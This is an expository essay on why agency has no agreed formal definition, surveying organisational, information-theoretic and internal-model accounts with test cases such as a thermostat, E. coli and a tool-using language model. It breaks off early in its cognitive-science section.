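# Why agency has no agreed formal definition in biology, cognitive science and reinforcement learning

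## What counts as an agent, and what a formal definition would do

Biologists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers loosely agree that an agent is a system that acts towards goals, and that agency is the capacity to do so. People are the obvious example, but some researchers also apply the word to bacteria, robots, companies and chess programs. All three fields build theories on the idea, but no formal definition is accepted in all three. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on agency in biology, the term can to some extent "mean whatever you want it to mean".

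The household thermostat is the clearest example of the problem. David Poole and Alan Mackworth call it an agent in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023). It senses the room, turns a heater on or off, and has a built-in preference for a pleasant temperature, even if it "arguably does not know" this. Their first edition also counted the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents.

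Researchers who start from living things tend to define agency more narrowly. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. They do not mention thermostats, but the temperature a householder sets on one is a clear example of such a norm. Abel, Barreto and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), treat the question as open. They take the examples of a rock and a thermostat from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ask what principle could decide whether either is an agent.

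Nobody in this dispute disagrees about how a thermostat works, so more facts about thermostats will not end it.

### What goes in and what comes out

A formal definition of agency is a rule that takes a mathematical description of a system and returns whether, or to what degree, the system is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues set a demanding standard for such a rule. The ideal definition would apply "almost automatically", even to a model whose variables have no labels to show which number is a temperature and which is a store of energy. It would separate the system from its environment, identify the norms the system has to meet and give an answer, with no further interpretation by the person using it. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their own definition is not complete.

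The usual verbal definitions fall far short of that standard. Abel and colleagues begin from a common and reasonable one, on which agency is a system's capacity to "steer outcomes toward a goal". A rock on a slope ends up at the bottom from many different starting points, but this definition doesn't settle whether the rock steered itself there. As Abel and colleagues observe, anyone can credit the rock with the goal of rolling down the hill, or even of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can likewise be credited with the goal of 20 degrees. Excluding these cases requires a criterion for what counts as a real goal, which the definition doesn't provide.

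Earlier definitions, many of them collected by Barandiaran and colleagues, have the same weakness. For the roboticist Pattie Maes, an agent is a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals" in a complex, changing environment. For Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook trained much of the field, it is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. These definitions depend on "tries", "perceiving" and "acting", each of which is about as hard to define as "agent". Russell and Norvig's definition also lets the observer decide what counts as an agent. New proposals continue to appear. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats agency as an organisational property of behaviour over time, and examines whole episodes of behaviour rather than single actions.

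Some researchers doubt that a strict definition of agency would be good to have. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, told Quanta Magazine that people turn such definitions into fixed criteria for deciding whether something is an agent or not, and that agency isn't all-or-none. His objection is fair for yes-or-no definitions but much weaker for a definition that assigns degrees of agency.

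### The vocabulary of a formal description

A few terms recur in nearly every formal proposal, and the thermostat is simple enough to illustrate most of them.

The *state* of a system is the set of values that specifies its condition at a given moment. For a basic thermostat, these are the set point, say 20 degrees, and whether the switch is on. The *input* is what the system receives from its environment at each step, here a temperature reading. The *output* is what the system sends back, here "on" or "off". A *policy* is a rule that determines the next output from the inputs so far. The thermostat's policy is to output "on" if the latest reading is below 20 and "off" otherwise.

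Policies can be random. In that case the rule returns a *probability distribution*, which is a list of the possible outputs with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. In symbols,

$$\pi(a_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

is the probability that a system with policy $\pi$ produces output $a_t$ after receiving the inputs $x_1$ to $x_t$. (Many treatments also include the system's own earlier outputs in that history.) The thermostat puts probability 1 on "on" whenever the latest reading is under 20. A cell that turns at random, but less often while its food is getting denser, has a policy too, with probabilities between 0 and 1.

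A *utility function* gives a number to each outcome. Combined with probabilities, it ranks actions by their expected utility, the average of the numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a warm room has a utility of 10, a cold one has a utility of 0, and running the heater subtracts 2. If the heater makes the room warm with probability 0.9, switching it on has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the room has a 0.3 chance of warming up anyway, leaving the heater off has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3. A system that maximises expected utility therefore switches it on. Reward, the central quantity in reinforcement learning, is a similar number that the system receives at each step.

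A *causal graph* is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first, with the rest held fixed, would change the second. For the thermostat, the arrows run from room temperature to the reading, from the reading to the heater, and from the heater to the room temperature a minute later. A correlation between two variables doesn't show whether changing one would change the other. On winter days the heater is often running when there is frost on the window, but scraping off the frost does nothing to the heater. Warming the sensor with a match turns the heater off.

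### Six test cases

It helps to test every definition on the same systems, such as a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat. A definition that counts the rock as an agent is probably too broad to distinguish agents from everything else. The thermostat is harder to classify because it corrects deviations from a target, but nothing happens to it if the room stays cold.

A swimming bacterium, such as *E. coli*, is an even harder case. It moves toward higher concentrations of nutrients by changing how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, switch their direction of rotation. This mechanism is simple and arguably similar to a thermostat's, but the bacterium starves if the mechanism fails.

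The other three are newer kinds of machine. One is a trained game-playing network whose weights no longer change. The weights are the numbers that determine the probability the network gives each move in a given board position. Such a network may beat every human player, but its policy stays exactly the same however many games it loses. Another is the training process that produced the network, a program that runs games and adjusts the weights to favour moves that led to wins. This process does change what it does in response to results, but it is much less clear whether it pursues a goal of its own or is just a procedure that people run.

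The last case is a language model that works with tools. The model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability distribution over what comes next. A surrounding program samples text from that distribution, carries out any commands in it, such as a web search or a piece of code, and adds the results to the model's input. The network's weights can stay fixed, but the growing text acts as a memory, so the system can abandon a plan that isn't working. It is also unclear whether the candidate agent is the network, the network together with the program, or both plus the person who gave the instructions.

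### Four concepts and one theory of action

People disagree partly because they use the word "agent" for several things. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes four concepts of an agent.

The *minimal* concept requires only that a system does something, rather than having something done to it. In an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food, or a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it. The movement counts as something the rat does if its immediate cause is inside the rat. Beating hearts, dividing cells and many machines pass this test. A species does not, because extinction happens to a species when its members die.

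AI researchers use the term *intelligent* agent for anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Both a thermostat and a plant growing towards the light meet this definition.

A *rational* agent, a concept from economics, is one whose choices maximise its utility. If an animal's choices are consistent enough (it takes A over B, B over C, and therefore A over C), then there is some utility function that it behaves as if it were maximising, whatever its psychology. Researchers have checked rats, pigeons and even insects for this consistency.

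An *intentional* agent is one whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour. Someone who walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some left is an intentional agent, but a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not.

So Poole and Mackworth can call the thermostat an agent in the second sense while a philosopher denies that it is one in the fourth, without either being wrong. This settles only part of the dispute. Okasha finds that none of the four senses captures what biologists mean when they single out organisms as agents, because a cell inside an animal, or the animal's immune system, also responds flexibly to its surroundings. The four senses seem to leave out autonomy. He also told Quanta Magazine that one should distinguish the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. The second claim, as-if agency,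 assumes much less and is close to Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational.

Philosophers of action have mostly worked on the intentional concept of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* attributes to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson a "standard conception" in which intentional action is the basic notion, other action derives from it, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still your action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The "standard theory" adds that a movement is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

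The hard part is defining "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and forms the intention to let go. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and intention caused the movement, but he didn't *do* anything. A causal graph with an arrow from intention to movement would therefore not be enough to identify an action. The definition would also have to specify which causal routes count.

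A theory built for people also fits the bacterium poorly. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie notes that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. James DiFrisco, a theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, goes further. He told Quanta Magazine that the term gets its meaning from human talk of beliefs, intentions and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to apply it to things that have none of these. A milder option, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is to treat the standard theory as describing one central kind of agency and leave room for more basic kinds.

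### What a definition has to supply

Barandiaran and colleagues look for a basic kind of agent. They start from a description they hope nobody will contest: an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. This description implies three conditions, which are a useful checklist for any other definition.

The first is *individuality*. A system must be distinct from its environment, and it must define that boundary itself. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If agents were like that, each would need an observer to identify it, and because the observer is also an agent, the explanation would never end.

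The second is *interactional asymmetry*, meaning that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. This is surprisingly hard to state. Energy won't do as the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind supply most of the energy and is still flying somewhere. Statistical influence has trouble too: for most of the descent, someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look nearly the same. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, that the agent modulates the interaction:

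$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, with each side influencing the other, but the third is asymmetrical because the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, $p$, during some interval $T$. For example, the diver's muscles push her off solid ground and into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede as a weakness that the person building the model often chooses what to write as a condition and what to write as an ordinary variable. In a model with unlabelled variables, that choice would not yet have been made.

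The third condition is *normativity*, which requires that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Planets don't meet this condition because they cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they don't succeed or fail by any norm of hers, so they are not actions. Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on five cases show that a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting others.

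| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming to feed itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they leave room for other self-sustaining organisations, such as a web of habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), likewise notes that being alive is not one of the three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes too far when it reads the account as requiring metabolism and infers that artificial systems lack even minimal agency.

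Abel and colleagues list *adaptivity* as a separate fourth condition, while Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as part of normativity. Adaptivity concerns whether, and how much, a system's inputs influence its outputs. Abel and colleagues argue that the answer depends on which changes one decides to count, and that the same is true of the other three conditions.

The frozen game-playing network shows why adaptivity deserves its own entry. It plays different moves on different boards, so in one sense it adapts constantly, but the rule connecting boards to moves never changes. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets a stronger condition, the ability to change the rules by which one's state changes. The frozen network fails this test if its rule is the mapping from boards to moves. The training process passes if the network's weights count as its rules, and fails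 if they are data that a fixed update procedure works on. For the language model, the result depends on whether the accumulated text counts as part of the system. If it does, the system rewrites its own instructions every time a search result comes back, but if the text is only input, the model follows one fixed policy throughout.

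## Biology: agents as systems that keep themselves alive

Many biologists and philosophers of biology define an agent as a system whose own activity keeps it in existence and whose most basic goal is to stay in existence. On this view, called the organisational account, a bacterium is an agent because it dies if it stops finding food, while a thermostat is not, because a cold room does it no harm.

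### Parts that rebuild one another

The account goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described the living cell as a network of processes that produces its own components. Metabolism makes the molecules that form the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for metabolism to continue, so neither lasts long without the other.

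The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman extended this account to include energy. Petrol burning in an engine's cylinder pushes a piston, whereas in the open it would only heat the air. The cylinder is a *constraint*, meaning that it channels a release of energy into work and is still there afterwards. An engine's cylinders are made in a factory, but a cell uses some of its work to build and repair its own constraints.

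Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made the idea precise in 2015. Something is a constraint on a process, over a given stretch of time, if the process would run differently without it and if it comes through the process unchanged. An enzyme fits, because it speeds up a reaction and emerges intact. Over hours or days, though, enzymes degrade. The cell survives only if other processes replace them, and those processes have constraints of their own, such as ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. Write $C_i \to C_j$ when constraint $C_j$ owes its existence to a process that $C_i$ channels. A set of constraints $\mathcal{C}$ has *organisational closure* when

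$$\text{for every } C_j \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there are } C_i, C_k \in \mathcal{C} \ (\text{both different from } C_j) \text{ with } C_i \to C_j \to C_k$$

So every member depends on another member and has another depending on it. Only this dependence is closed, since food and energy still flow in, and waste and heat flow out.

In *E. coli*, a simplified version of the loop starts with proteins in the membrane that let sugar into the cell. Enzymes break the sugar down, and the energy this releases pumps protons out of the cell, which charges the membrane like a battery. Protons flowing back into the cell drive the motors of the flagella. Energy from the sugar also powers the ribosomes, which build new transport proteins, enzymes and motors. The flagella are part of the loop because they let the cell swim to more sugar when food is patchy.

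Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, credits the organisational account with distinguishing cells, in purely physical terms, from flames and hurricanes, which merely organise themselves, and from artefacts, whose goals come from a designer. A candle flame sustains itself in a sense, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But it doesn't qualify as an agent, since it has no set of parts that rebuild one another and somebody else made the wick.

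### From staying alive to doing well

Closure is also supposed to explain why a bacterium can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The flagella push the cell towards sugar, the sugar supplies energy, and the energy builds flagella. So the cell has flagella partly because of what its flagella did earlier. Álvaro Moreno and Mossio, whose 2015 book is the fullest statement of the account, conclude that the goal of such parts is to maintain the whole organisation, and that their norm is the set of conditions the organisation needs to exist. On this account, a jammed flagellum is failing whether or not anyone designed it or is observing it.

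This move is attractive because it derives a standard from ordinary causes and effects, but it is also the weakest step in the account. It is a fact of chemistry that a cell must take in sugar *if it is to survive*. A flame must likewise melt wax to keep burning, yet a flame that goes out hasn't made a mistake. Defenders can reply that closure makes the difference, since a flagellum has a role in a system of mutually dependent parts and melted wax doesn't. But they need a further argument to show why mutual dependence should make what a cell must do to survive something it ought to do.

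Fulda has two more specific complaints. The first is that robust systems usually have several ways to reach the same end, so an animal's action may have been enough to keep it alive without being necessary. "It had to do this to survive" is therefore often false of perfectly good actions. The second is that most failures don't kill. A lizard that misses an insect has failed at what it was trying to do, but it survives. If the norm is to meet the conditions of existence, any system that still exists has met it, so the norm can't count the lizard's miss as a failure.

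Treating viability as a matter of degree could soften the second complaint, since a missed meal brings starvation a little closer. Reproduction is harder to accommodate. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) describes the males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, which mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, heavy parasite loads and dying liver tissue, and then die. Males that experimenters kept away from females lived longer, so they did better by the standard of self-maintenance. Some organisational theorists have tried to extend the self-maintaining system across generations, treating parents and offspring as one continuing organisation, but then the individual animal's survival no longer sets the norm. Rival theories avoid the problem by deriving purposes from natural selection or from the pattern of the behaviour itself.

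### Moreno's minimal agent

If closure were enough for agency, a cell that sits in rich broth and lets food drift in would be an agent. Moreno distinguishes constitutive processes, which make the system what it is, from interactive processes, which manage its dealings with its surroundings, and he requires the second kind for agency. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, sets out his model of a minimal agent. The agent needs a metabolic network that produces it and a regulatory subsystem that responds to conditions detected in the environment by adjusting how the agent changes them, in a way that helps the agent persist. This subsystem must be "dynamically decoupled" from metabolism, meaning that its moment-to-moment activity isn't just a by-product of the chemistry that keeps the cell going.

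*E. coli* has such a subsystem. Receptors in its membrane bind sugar molecules, and chemical tags on the receptors record the concentration from a few seconds earlier. If the present level is higher than the recorded one, the cell makes less of a signalling molecule that causes its motors to reverse, so it keeps swimming straight. If the level is falling, the motors reverse sooner, and the cell tumbles and swims off in a random direction. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the sugar.

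Experiments show this decoupling. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it, so the cells were responding to galactose as a signal rather than as nourishment. This is also a clear case of error by the organisational standard, because the steering worked but did not benefit the cell.

When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, *E. coli* switches on a group of genes called the *lac* operon and starts digesting lactose instead. That response changes the cell's own metabolism but not its surroundings, so it doesn't by itself meet Moreno's demand. Swimming does, even though it doesn't move the sugar, because Moreno counts moving to a place with different conditions as altering one's environment, according to Quanta Magazine. The relevant environment is the fluid touching the cell, which changes as the cell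 swims.

Ball (2023) reports in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that Moreno excludes viruses from the definition because they lack autonomy, and excludes self-propelled inorganic particles and the cells of grid-based computer simulations because they cannot have goals.

Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) do not accept the extra demand. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, they place agency in the cell's inner processes too. When a membrane stiffens, for example, the cell builds in more unsaturated fatty acids to keep it fluid, and they regard this as activity in the full sense. On their view, there is no life without agency. This view is simple, but it makes "agent" apply to exactly the same things as "living", so distinguishing a cell that steers from one that merely keeps itself going requires another term.

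Symbiosis challenges both versions. Militello describes *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. It has kept genes for parts of the flagellum but cannot swim, and probably uses the proteins they encode to transport other proteins. He also describes *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives in termite guts. It has four flagella, but spirochaete bacteria attached to its surface propel it, and when experimenters killed or starved the bacteria, it stopped moving. Militello concludes that a larger organisation forms partly by taking control of its members' movement, which restricts their agency without always abolishing it. If he is right, a definition in this tradition has to allow for degrees of agency.

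### Viability as a quantity

Closure is either present or absent in a diagram of dependencies, which a researcher has to draw. Another line of work starts from measurable quantities.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, proposed in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that every animal has a few *essential variables* that must stay within limits if it is to survive. One of his examples was blood glucose, which in humans should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If $e(t)$ is the list of essential variables at time $t$ and $K$ is the region within all the limits, the animal is viable as long as

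$$e(t) \in K$$

Behaviour is adaptive, in Ashby's sense, if it keeps the essential variables inside $K$. For the bacterium, these would include its energy store and the voltage across its membrane. Swimming up the gradient is adaptive because it keeps the energy store from falling below its lower limit.

Ashby also built a machine that did this, the *homeostat*. It had four connected units, each with a needle. Whenever a needle strayed too far, its unit kept changing its own wiring at random until all the needles settled. The homeostat satisfies the formula, but Ashby chose the limits, and a needle out of range did the machine no harm. So the formula needs a separate argument about where $K$ comes from. In an organism, $K$ is the region it must stay within to keep existing.

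Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert turned that idea into a measure in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). A system can share a lot of information with its surroundings without using any of it, as a rock does when its temperature tracks the weather. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information *semantic* if the system's continued existence depends on it. To identify it, they imagine destroying the initial correlation between the system $X$ and its environment $Y$ while leaving the statistics of each intact. They then let the physics run until time $\tau$ and measure how much worse the system fares than it would have with the correlation intact.

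In symbols, the scrambled starting point replaces the joint distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$ with the product $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by negative entropy, on the grounds that organisms persist by staying in a small set of ordered states:

$$V(p) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad \Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau})$$

Here $p_{X_\tau}$ is the distribution of the system's states at time $\tau$ in the ordinary run, and $\hat{p}_{X_\tau}$ is the distribution after scrambling. The difference $\Delta V$ is the value of the information to the system.

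A toy bacterium makes this concrete. Food lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The cell carries one bit of memory that always points to the correct side, and it swims wherever the memory points. If it finds food, it ends up in a single healthy resting state. If it doesn't, it dies and its material ends up in any of 1,024 disordered arrangements with equal probability. (A real cell would have unimaginably more.)

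In the ordinary run the cell always eats. It is certain to be in the resting state, the entropy is 0 bits, and $V = 0$. Now scramble. The memory still says "left" half the time and the food is still on the left half the time, but the two no longer have anything to do with each other, so the cell starves in half of all runs. Not knowing whether it is alive contributes 1 bit of entropy. Not knowing which of the 1,024 arrangements a dead cell is in contributes another 10 bits, in half the cases:

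$$V = -(1 + 0.5 \times 10) = -6, \qquad \Delta V = 0 - (-6) = 6 \text{ bits}$$

The cell held one bit of information, which was worth six bits of viability. If its memory is right only 90 per cent of the time, the cell holds about 0.53 bits about the food. The entropy of the ordinary run is then about 1.47 bits, and the value of the information falls to about 4.53 bits.

Suppose the cell also contains a pigment that records whether the laboratory light is on, and that the light doesn't affect the cell's survival. The cell then shares two bits with its surroundings, but only one is semantic, because scrambling the pigment wouldn't affect survival. In general, the amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that preserves the system's full viability.

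A real *E. coli* renews its record every few seconds, so scrambling it once would do little damage. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of the measure, which disrupts the flow of information throughout the run. In 2023, Sowinski and colleagues applied this version to a simulated forager with a food sensor, using expected lifetime as the measure of viability. Adding noise to the sensor made almost no difference up to a critical level, beyond which the forager's lifetime dropped sharply. The forager therefore didn't need much of the information it sensed to stay alive.

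Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. This is close to the rule Barandiaran and colleagues wanted, which could be applied to a model with unlabelled variables. A rock scores zero because it persists whether or not its temperature tracks the weather. The definition also fits the organisational account's idea of a norm, without referring to what a system "ought" to do.

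However, a bacterium in evenly mixed broth scores close to zero on this measure, because there is nothing useful to know about where the food is. The same cell can therefore gain or lose agency when its surroundings change. Negative entropy is also a crude stand-in for life, because a cell frozen solid is in a very narrow range of states and would count as highly viable. Somebody still has to choose $\tau$ and decide which variables belong to $X$, a problem that the theory of Markov blankets is meant to solve.

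### Moving the candidate somewhere else

Biologists attribute agency to genes, cells, tissues and colonies as well as to organisms. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) offers a simple way to sort these claims, which is to isolate the entity and place it at random elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. If it survives only when returned to a particular place in a larger system, any goals belong to that system.

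| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell generally doesn't copy it, because it lacks a starting point for replication; outside the nucleus the cell may destroy it | No |
| Human chromosome | The cell doesn't copy it outside the nucleus, but can if it lands back inside | Only within the nucleus, in a limited sense |
| Autonomous retrotransposon | It encodes the proteins needed to copy itself into new places in the genome | Yes, within the cell |
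| Non-autonomous retrotransposon | It copies itself only where other retrotransposons supply the proteins | Depends on its neighbours |
| Cell | Free-living cells thrive and many body cells survive for a time; long motor neurons don't | Often |
| Tissue | A skin graft dies unless it connects to enough blood vessels | Generally no |
| Organ | It fails unless surgeons reconnect it to vessels and nerves | Generally no |
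| Organism | It carries on | In most cases |
| Social insect colony | Beekeepers move whole hives routinely | In many cases |

The test identifies only candidates. Bourrat and Barron decline to say which candidates really have goals, because that would draw them into arguments about whether a bacterium represents anything. They also consider only survival and reproduction as goals, though a cheetah's goal might equally be to catch a particular gazelle or to leave offspring, depending on the timescale.

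Whether an entity qualifies as an agent depends on what counts as its normal environment. Bourrat and Barron define this as the components, conditions and interactions that the entity typically deals with, and admit that the choice is "to some degree arbitrary". They compare it to the reference-class problem in probability, where a person's chance of dying this year depends on whether one counts her as a woman, a smoker or a mountaineer. The choice matters for the retrotransposons, because the same stretch of DNA qualifies in one cell but not in another.

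Lab-grown meat and organoids, which are miniature organ-like structures grown from stem cells, look like counterexamples because they are tissues that live outside any body. Bourrat and Barron reply that if the environment is the laboratory, an organoid placed at random in it would die. That is true, but the test also allows the environment to be the inside of the incubator, where the organoid would do much better.

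The relocation test's results also conflict with Moreno's. A retrotransposon has no metabolism, maintains no boundary, and depends on a host cell for almost everything. It still passes the relocation test, whereas Moreno excludes viruses because they lack autonomy. The relocation test is about whether something can persist and copy itself in the right surroundings, while Moreno's criterion is about whether it makes and steers itself. The two usually agree for organisms, so they are easy to mistake for a single criterion.

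### Does evolutionary biology need the concept?

Even if one of these definitions is right, calling organisms agents might not help explain them. The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that it does. According to Quanta Magazine, they hold that agency can fill "explanatory gaps" that gene-focused biology leaves about how organisms develop and inherit traits and how new traits arise. By agency they mean a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions.

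The most persuasive illustration is what evolutionary biologists call behavioural drive, in which a change in behaviour leads to genetic change. For example, a group of animals might start eating a new plant without any gene causing them to, and the new diet then changes which genetic variants do well.

DiFrisco and Gawne deny that agency explains anything here, mainly because they consider such explanations circular. Sultan and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reliably attains or maintains by making adaptive responses across a range of conditions. DiFrisco and Gawne object that a system's behaviour alone is consistent with too many goals. Multicellular organisms tend reliably towards death, from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and most also stay close to the ground. Attributing one goal rather than another would require some detectable feature of the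 system other than the outcomes themselves. Without such a feature, saying "the wound healed because the organism pursues healing" only repeats that the wound healed and doesn't help predict when healing will fail.

DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that the organism *as a whole* directs its parts. To test a causal claim, an experimenter changes one thing and looks for a change in another. Nobody can change a whole yeast cell without changing its parts, so no experiment could show that the whole was responsible and the parts were not. In the cases that biologists do understand, the cause is a specific property. For example, the voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes its ion channels, and nobody calls the voltage an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that agency is a concept "without a research program", because natural selection already explains why organisms are goal-directed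 and mechanisms explain how.

Sultan told Quanta Magazine that critics had misunderstood the proposal. She described agency as the physical outcome of natural processes, with no conscious desire or intention and nothing "spooky" about it. She considers it a testable hypothesis that agency is widespread. Her reply answers the suspicion of mysticism better than the charge of circularity, which is about what the hypothesis predicts.

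In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argues that agency is a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and not a rival to mechanism or selection. No one objects to the word "photosynthesis" on the grounds that the process consists of light absorption and electron transfer. Selection also leaves further questions open. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't tell us when a particular fox will give up, and knowing that hunger is adaptive doesn't explain how a brain produces it. Ball concedes that some advocates have made the stronger claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, and he calls their demand for a detectable sign of goals "a good point". He replies that such signs exist, for example in the fox's decision-making circuits.

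In effect, Ball gives up agency as an explanation in order to keep it as a subject of study. That seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than the tone of the exchange suggests. DiFrisco and Gawne treat Moreno's and Kauffman's work separately, because it defines agency through self-maintaining chemistry that can be explained without agency. Their only objection to that work is that it doesn't need the word "agency". A measure like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's could supply the detectable feature they ask for, since it relies on an intervention rather than on inferring a goal from the outcome. But their challenge to show concrete research that the concept makes possible has not been met. According to Quanta Magazine, no proper theory of agency yet exists to support a research programme, and the argument was still going in 2026, when Svensson published an article on it in *Philosophy, Theory,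 and Practice in Biology*.

Bourrat and Barron separate the question of whether something is an agent from the question of whether it is useful to describe it as one. A heart fails the relocation test, yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is a good explanation and much shorter than one in terms of fluid dynamics. Genes fail the test too, but Richard Dawkins's picture of them as agents trying to multiply has been very productive. Such shorthand can also hide a mistake. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her. So usefulness is a poor guide to what is really an agent, and a definition of agency can be sound without improving every explanation in biology.

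### Software that pursues goals without maintaining itself

The organisational account fits poorly with machines that are very good at pursuing goals. A language model working on a programming task may try one fix after another for hours, but its weights stay the same even if every fix fails. No part of the program rebuilds any other part, and engineers and power stations keep it running. Scrambling the link between what it has read and the code it is working on would ruin its work but not affect its survival, so its semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense is about zero. The same is true of the frozen game-playing network and the thermostat.

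Defenders of the account generally accept this result. In his 2023 survey, Ball says that programming a robot gives it only "a kind of pseudo-agency", because the goal comes from the designer. Fulda likewise calls the goals of missiles and thermostats derivative. But Fulda grants that such machines are purposive, in that they reach an end from different starting points and adjust when something gets in the way. Self-maintenance doesn't explain that ability, which a guided missile and a hunting cheetah share. It also doesn't explain the difference between a chess program that plays well and one that plays badly, since both would last equally long on a disk.

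Survival matters again if the system is widened to include a company that uses the model. The company may withdraw a model that performs badly and keep paying for one that performs well, so over a year or two the model's existence does depend on what it does. But the self-maintaining system is then the company, or the company and the model together, and its norm is commercial survival, which the model was not working towards when it fixed the code.

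Self-copying software creates the opposite difficulty. A computer worm dropped onto a random machine in a vulnerable network will persist and multiply without anyone setting it up there. Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, but if extended to software, it would make the worm a better candidate for having goals than a program that beats every human at chess.

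## Cognitive science: agents as systems with an internal model

Many cognitive scientists define agents by how they choose actions rather than by how they stay alive. On this view, an agent has an internal model, a set of states that represent its surroundings, and uses it to predict the results of its actions. A person planning a journey and a chess program comparing the positions its moves would produce both fit this description, although the program doesn't have to keep itself alive. The view therefore includes some of the goal-seeking machines that the organisational account leaves out. Its main difficulty is that some definitions of "model" are so broad that almost anything has one.

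### Trying actions out before taking them

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. The organism can test an action on the model and discard it if the result is bad, which is safer than testing it in the world.

The formula for expected utility shows why something like an internal model seems unavoidable. To compare actions, a system needs $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of each outcome given each action. The outcomes haven't happened yet, so they can't affect the choice, and something that already exists has to stand in for them.

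An experiment with rats provided early evidence of internal models. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. Once food appeared, these rats almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They had apparently learned the layout before they had any use for it. Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* (1983) extended the idea to human reasoning. Someone who hears that the fork is left of the knife and the knife is left of the spoon imagines the three in a row and sees that the fork is left of the spoon.

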